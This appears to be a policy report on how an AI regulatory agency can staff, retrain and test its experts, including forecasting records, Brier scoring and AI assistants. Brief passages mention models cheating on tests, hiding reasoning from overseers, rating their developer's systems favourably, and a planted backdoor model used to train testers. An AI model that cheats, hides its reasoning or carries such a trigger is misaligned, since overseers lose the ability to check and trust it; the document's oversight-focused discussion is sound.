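The easiest way to change the staff mix is to rewrite the job profile whenever someone leaves. If people stay three years on average, about 13 of 40 posts fall vacant each year, and the agency can move all of them to new subjects without dismissing anyone. But managers tend to advertise for someone like the person who left, because the old description is ready to use. The Commission has kept more freedom by promising, in its 2026 call, to match recruits to the AI Office's "evolving needs" and by leaving their final job titles and descriptions open. The drawback is that candidates can't be sure what work they will be doing.

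Retraining is faster when the old and new specialisms are close. For instance, a machine-learning engineer who tests chatbots can learn to test agents in a few months. The agency could also rotate people, for example by lending a chatbot tester to the cyber team for half a year. The tester would learn how that team works and which of its methods could be useful elsewhere, but the home team would be one person short.

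An agency can also keep a few posts unassigned until it sees what it needs. In a team of 40, leaving three posts empty would reduce capacity by 7.5%, and a finance ministry looking for savings would notice them first. It is safer to fill them with people on short secondments, so that the posts become free on a known date.

Suppose the agency has two specialists in AI agents and needs ten. Filling a post takes six months, and retraining someone takes three. If the agency relied only on vacancies, it would wait about seven months for eight people to leave and another six to fill the last post, about 13 months in total. If it also retrained two people and filled three unassigned posts, it would need only three departures and could finish in about nine months. Every post it converts leaves another subject with less cover, so it should decide in advance which work it can drop.

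Fixed-term posts change the staff mix on schedule, but each person who leaves takes knowledge with them, such as what a developer promised two years ago or why the agency chose a particular threshold. The table shows this trade-off for a team of 40, using the three-year pace from the earlier illustration. It assumes that recruits start at once with current knowledge, and that people with old and new knowledge are equally likely to leave.

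| Average stay | Current without any retraining | Staff with at least two years at the agency | People to retrain each year to keep 80% current |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 74% | 26% | 2 |
| 3 years | 59% | 51% | 5 |
| 6 years | 42% | 72% | 6 |

Short stays keep knowledge fresh, but only a quarter of the staff would remember a case from two years ago. With an average stay of six years, nearly three-quarters would, and the agency would need to retrain only about four more people a year. Retraining therefore looks like a much better way to stay current than rapid turnover, but only if it works. Deming and Noray found that experienced graduates leave fast-changing occupations, which suggests that some people can't keep up or don't want to.

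Some experienced staff who no longer want to test each new model could move to work that changes more slowly, such as writing standards or preparing court cases. The Commission also wants its operations specialists and legal officers to help with knowledge management, which is sensible because their skills go out of date more slowly than the testers' do. They can record each decision and the reasons for it, so that a specialist who arrives three years later can tell whether those reasons still apply.

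## Checking whether today's experts can judge tomorrow's systems

An agency can retrain its staff and rewrite its job profiles without finding out whether its people can judge the newest models. Scherer feared that experts on today's AI would struggle to assess the risks of future AI. They might fail to predict what the next systems will do, or misjudge a system even when they can run and test it.

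Someone can be bad at prediction and good at assessment. A doctor who never expected a patient to develop diabetes can still diagnose it from a blood test. But most of the evidence concerns prediction, because anyone can compare a dated forecast with what happened. Assessments are harder to score, since the harm an official warned about may never occur, perhaps because the warning led people to prevent it.

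### Experts' forecasts of AI progress

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, so it was unclear what made them experts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began to score their predictions, and researchers now do the same with predictions about AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament on threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The 169 participants were either experts on these subjects or "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Over five months and four stages, they made forecasts and wrote arguments meant to improve other people's forecasts. When FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the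 172 questions had an answer. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
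| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did, and climate technology to progress faster. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering on their own subject. The typical member of either group did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Extending a trend can't show whether a model is dangerous, which is another reason not to treat forecasting skill as a measure of all expertise.

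AI researchers did better in an older survey. In 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as writing simple Python code or folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts. The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. They also had some idea of which tasks would become feasible first, because their forecasts became much less accurate when Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the tasks. AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

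Researchers' later forecasts have done worse in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that estimate.

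The wording of a survey can change the answers. When the 2016 survey's organisers asked when there would be an even chance of human-level AI, the median answer was 40 years, but when they asked for the probability within 40 years, the median answer was only 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That bias should have made the forecasts predict progress too early, but most of the forecasts above predicted it too late.

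Forecasts of harm matter more to a regulator than forecasts of test scores, but they seem to be less reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills they expected 62%, and the best score was 82%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with little training. An official who shares that doubt may never run the trial that would test it, and so may misjudge the system.

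### Specialists and generalists

It isn't clear that AI specialists forecast AI better than good generalists do, though in FRI's tournament they gave the right answers on AI more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and also found that AI experts were closer than superforecasters. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. They can see their own unreleased models, so part of their success may come from information that an agency could get with the same access.

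In other contests, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, generalist forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests, but experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

Generalists may also be quicker to change their minds. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters to record what they believe and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts did over nine months. By then the two groups' forecasts were nearly the same. Superforecasters even expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

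An agency gains more by combining forecasts than by choosing the right kind of forecaster. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate group beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations. The median of everyone's forecasts beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant into roughly the top sixth. But a median can hide strong disagreement. On FRI's later panel, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. When experts are this divided, an agency should find out what each side knows before combining their forecasts.

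### March to November 2026

AI has advanced so quickly in 2026 that even recent knowledge is unreliable. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model must navigate unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all of them, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

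That run used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. An official still relying on the March results would have been badly wrong by either score. But even someone who had never used ARC-AGI-3 could have asked about the setup, and would then have known not to compare the 100% with another model's score on the standard setup.

FRI's panel was similarly surprised in the spring. Between 20 April and 11 May, its members forecast the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours.

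Professional AI forecasters also missed the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the extent to which AI now speeds up AI research "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had given an even chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down.

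### Knowledge that lasts and knowledge that dates

These surprises may make experts worse at assessing AI systems, depending on what kind of knowledge the experts use. Some of that knowledge has little to do with how a particular model works.

Experimental design is a good example. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in an office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Months later, newer models with better tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when Anthropic installed the same system at the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Someone trained in experiments wouldn't need to understand the newer models to doubt that success with the developer's own staff would carry over to strangers.

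Statistical knowledge also carries over. Ten attempts are still a small sample, however capable the model is. Much of what security testers know still applies too, such as how attackers choose a target and how a small permission can lead to a larger one. An agent that can use a company's email is a new kind of target, but testers can still start by asking what it can access and who can send it instructions.

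Experts' knowledge of the harm itself stays current longest. A new model does not change which steps in making a pathogen require a laboratory. But a virologist can't work out from that knowledge how much help the model gives. Epoch AI mentions a study in which both biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated that help.

Knowledge of particular tests goes out of date much faster. The best score on the FrontierMath test was 2% when Epoch AI's forecasters first saw a question about it, about 40% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. Once most good models score above 90%, a test hardly distinguishes between them, and knowing how to run it is of little use. Categories of risk change as well. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in 2025, so Epoch AI could not settle whether that risk had risen.

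Some testers also judge a model partly by the reasoning it writes before it answers. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Testers who have learned to spot cheating mainly by reading that reasoning will need another way to find it.

Legal experts can have outdated assumptions too. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act rests on the unstated assumptions that officials can draw a clear boundary around a system when a company puts it into use, and that its risks will stay fairly stable afterward. An official who shares these assumptions might assess an agent once before release and not reassess it, even after a customer connects it to new tools.

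| Knowledge | How well it carries over | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental design and statistics | Very well | The expert studies the wrong question |
| Security testing | Well, apart from particular tricks | An agent offers ways in that networks did not |
| The harm itself | Very well | The expert guesses how much a model adds to it |
| Particular tests and scores | Badly | A high score stops meaning anything |
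| Reading a model's reasoning | Badly | The model no longer writes down what matters |

Most of an assessor's training therefore probably stays useful for longer than the forecasting record suggests. In the Fable 5 case, independent security experts could judge a flaw in a new model by comparing it with what older models could do. Still, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Trials of new drugs can follow methods that doctors have tested for decades, but even a very good statistician has to improvise when designing a trial of an AI agent. They also advise policymakers to be ready to replace a metric altogether as well as update its threshold, so an agency needs people who can recognise when a metric should be replaced.

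### Testing the agency's own staff

An agency can score its own staff much as FRI scored its forecasters, because it runs evaluations regularly and soon learns the results. Before each evaluation, every tester writes down a probability for each important outcome. Afterwards, the agency calculates each forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a tester gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. If the tester gave it 60%, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

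Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. Levermore scored the researchers in the 2016 survey at 0.21. According to *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI. The two groups answered different questions, so we can't tell from the scores who forecast better, but both did only modestly better than someone who always says 50%.

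Forecasts about the Millennium problems show how much experts' accuracy can depend on the deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. If OpenAI's 2026 solution counts as a yes, the Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16 (lower is better), and the experts, who thought AI would probably succeed eventually, were badly wrong about how soon. An agency deciding whether to hire mathematicians next year would have needed the 2027 forecast, which was the least accurate of the three.

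The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a tester believes the chance of an event is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. A tester who believes 30% but reports 10% to reassure a manager can expect to score 0.25 instead of 0.21.

In this invented example, two testers make predictions about a new agent.

| Outcome | Tester A | Tester B | Did it happen? | A's score | B's score |
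| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It breaks into the test network at least once in ten attempts | 60% | 10% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Attackers get past its safeguards within a day | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| It helps beginners plan a fraud better than a web search does | 30% | 20% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| It cheats on at least one test | 50% | 5% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | | 0.14 | 0.44 |

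Tester B was closer on two of the four questions but made two confident mistakes. Both were about what the model does when it acts by itself, which suggests that B knows chatbots better than agents. This pattern is more useful here than the average, and a manager could respond to it by lending B to the cyber team for a few months.

Four questions are far too few to rank people. Suppose a good tester always says 80% or 20% and is right four times out of five. The tester's expected score is 0.16, but over ten questions they have a 12% chance of scoring worse than someone who always says 50%. Over 40 questions, that chance falls below 1%. Forecasts about the same model also tend to be wrong together, because if a model is stronger than expected, testers will underestimate it on most questions. Forty questions spread over eight models are therefore better evidence than forty about one.

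The agency should also score the predictions of a simple rule, such as "the next model will improve as much as the last one did". If the staff's predictions aren't more accurate than the rule's, the agency can use the rule for planning and let the staff spend their time on testing. It should also keep the scores out of decisions about pay, or people will propose only questions they're sure about.

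To measure how well its experts assess models, and not just how well they predict, the agency can repeat old assessments. If it still has access to a model from two years ago, it can run the original tasks again with today's methods. Suppose the first testers found that the model completed 20% of the hacking tasks, and their successors get the same model to complete 50%. The model hasn't changed, so the first team must have underestimated it. The agency can then check whether its current methods would miss something similar. Developers withdraw old models, so the agency needs to arrange continued access in advance.

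If nobody can run the old model, staff can reread the file and sort the errors by whether the assessor overlooked evidence in the file or the evidence did not yet exist, in which case no expert could have done better. People who know how a case ended tend to think the answer was obvious, so it is better to give the file to colleagues who weren't involved and hide the outcome until they have written their own conclusion.

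The agency can also have outsiders redo a sample of its assessments without seeing the original conclusions. Two assessors who approve most models will usually agree by chance. If each independently approves 90% of models, they will agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 85% would show very little. The sample would be more informative if half of it came from cases where the staff found a serious problem or were unsure. The outsiders should also have a different background from the staff, since people with the same training may make the same mistake.

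None of these checks fully solves the problem that the right answer may be unknown. The agency can avoid this problem by asking a contractor to train a small model with a hidden ability, such as writing malicious code only after a certain phrase. It then gives the model to its testers without telling them what to look for. Because the contractor knows the answer, the agency can directly measure whether the testers find something they didn't expect. A small model is easier to examine than a frontier model, so a pass is weaker evidence that the testers can examine frontier models than a failure is that they can't.

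### AI systems as assistants

If experts are scarce and their knowledge goes out of date, an agency could use AI to supply some of the missing expertise. Forecasting is the ability researchers have measured best. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters still did somewhat better than the best models on the ForecastBench benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same benchmark.

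Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared AI systems, which keep improving, with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but FRI acknowledges the same weakness. In a newer contest, people and AI systems answered the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but not by a statistically significant margin. In mid-2025 the professionals had won clearly. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the team of the best ten, so an agency would have to choose its tools carefully.

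Price is a large part of AI forecasting's appeal. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. With an AI system, an agency could get a forecast for every risk on its list and update it after each release. But Alexander also lists what researchers don't yet know, including how well AI handles conditional questions. Regulators often ask these, for example how much misuse would fall if they required a certain safeguard. If they do require it, they may never learn what would have happened without it.

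AI could also help with assessment by writing test tasks, reading long safety reports or attacking another model thousands of times. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that regulators will have to use AI to keep up, and that governments already know how to rely on someone with greater expertise. Legislatures delegate work to agencies that understand a subject better than they do. Courts can't always judge whether an agency's decision was right, but they can check whether the agency gave its reasons and considered all the evidence.

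Caputo would apply similar rules to AI. People would delegate specific tasks to AI systems with clear instructions, require reasons for the results, and approve important decisions themselves. For example, an AI system might research and propose a threshold for when a model needs a full evaluation, but an accountable official would accept or reject the proposal.

However, the official may be unable to tell whether the proposal is good. Caputo recognises this danger and hopes that tools for inspecting a model's workings, including its written reasoning, will give people more insight into AI decisions than they have into human ones. This is less likely if models write down less of the reasoning that matters. An agency's staff can also be questioned in court about how they reached a decision, whereas an AI system's explanation may be a plausible story it produced afterwards.

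The objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. If an assistant claims that a piece of code breaks into a system, a tester can run the code. If it claims that page 40 of a report contradicts page 12, an official can read both pages. But if it finds nothing wrong with a report, the official can be sure only by repeating the whole check.

Suppose a developer's report has 100 sections, ten of which contain a serious flaw. An assistant flags nine of the flawed sections and nine sound ones. Staff then have 18 sections to check instead of 100, but they miss one flaw. To estimate how many flaws the assistant misses, they also have to read some of the other 82 sections. If they read 20 at random, they have only a 24% chance of finding the remaining flaw. They would need to do this with many reports before they knew how far to trust the assistant.

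The most capable assistants also come from the companies that an AI agency oversees. A model might rate its own developer's systems too favorably, or make the same mistakes as those systems because it learned from similar data. An agency can reduce this risk by comparing answers from rival developers' models, although the comparison won't reveal mistakes that all the models make. A developer also won't want a rival's servers to process its confidential safety report, so the agency may have to run a somewhat weaker model on its own computers.

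AI assistants could let a small team read and test far more, but the team still needs people who can find a flaw without help. Junior staff who only check what an assistant has flagged may not learn to do this. The agency could have every tester review a few reports a year alone, before seeing the assistant's answer, and record which flaws the tester and the assistant each found. Those reviews would keep staff in practice and show where the assistant is weak.
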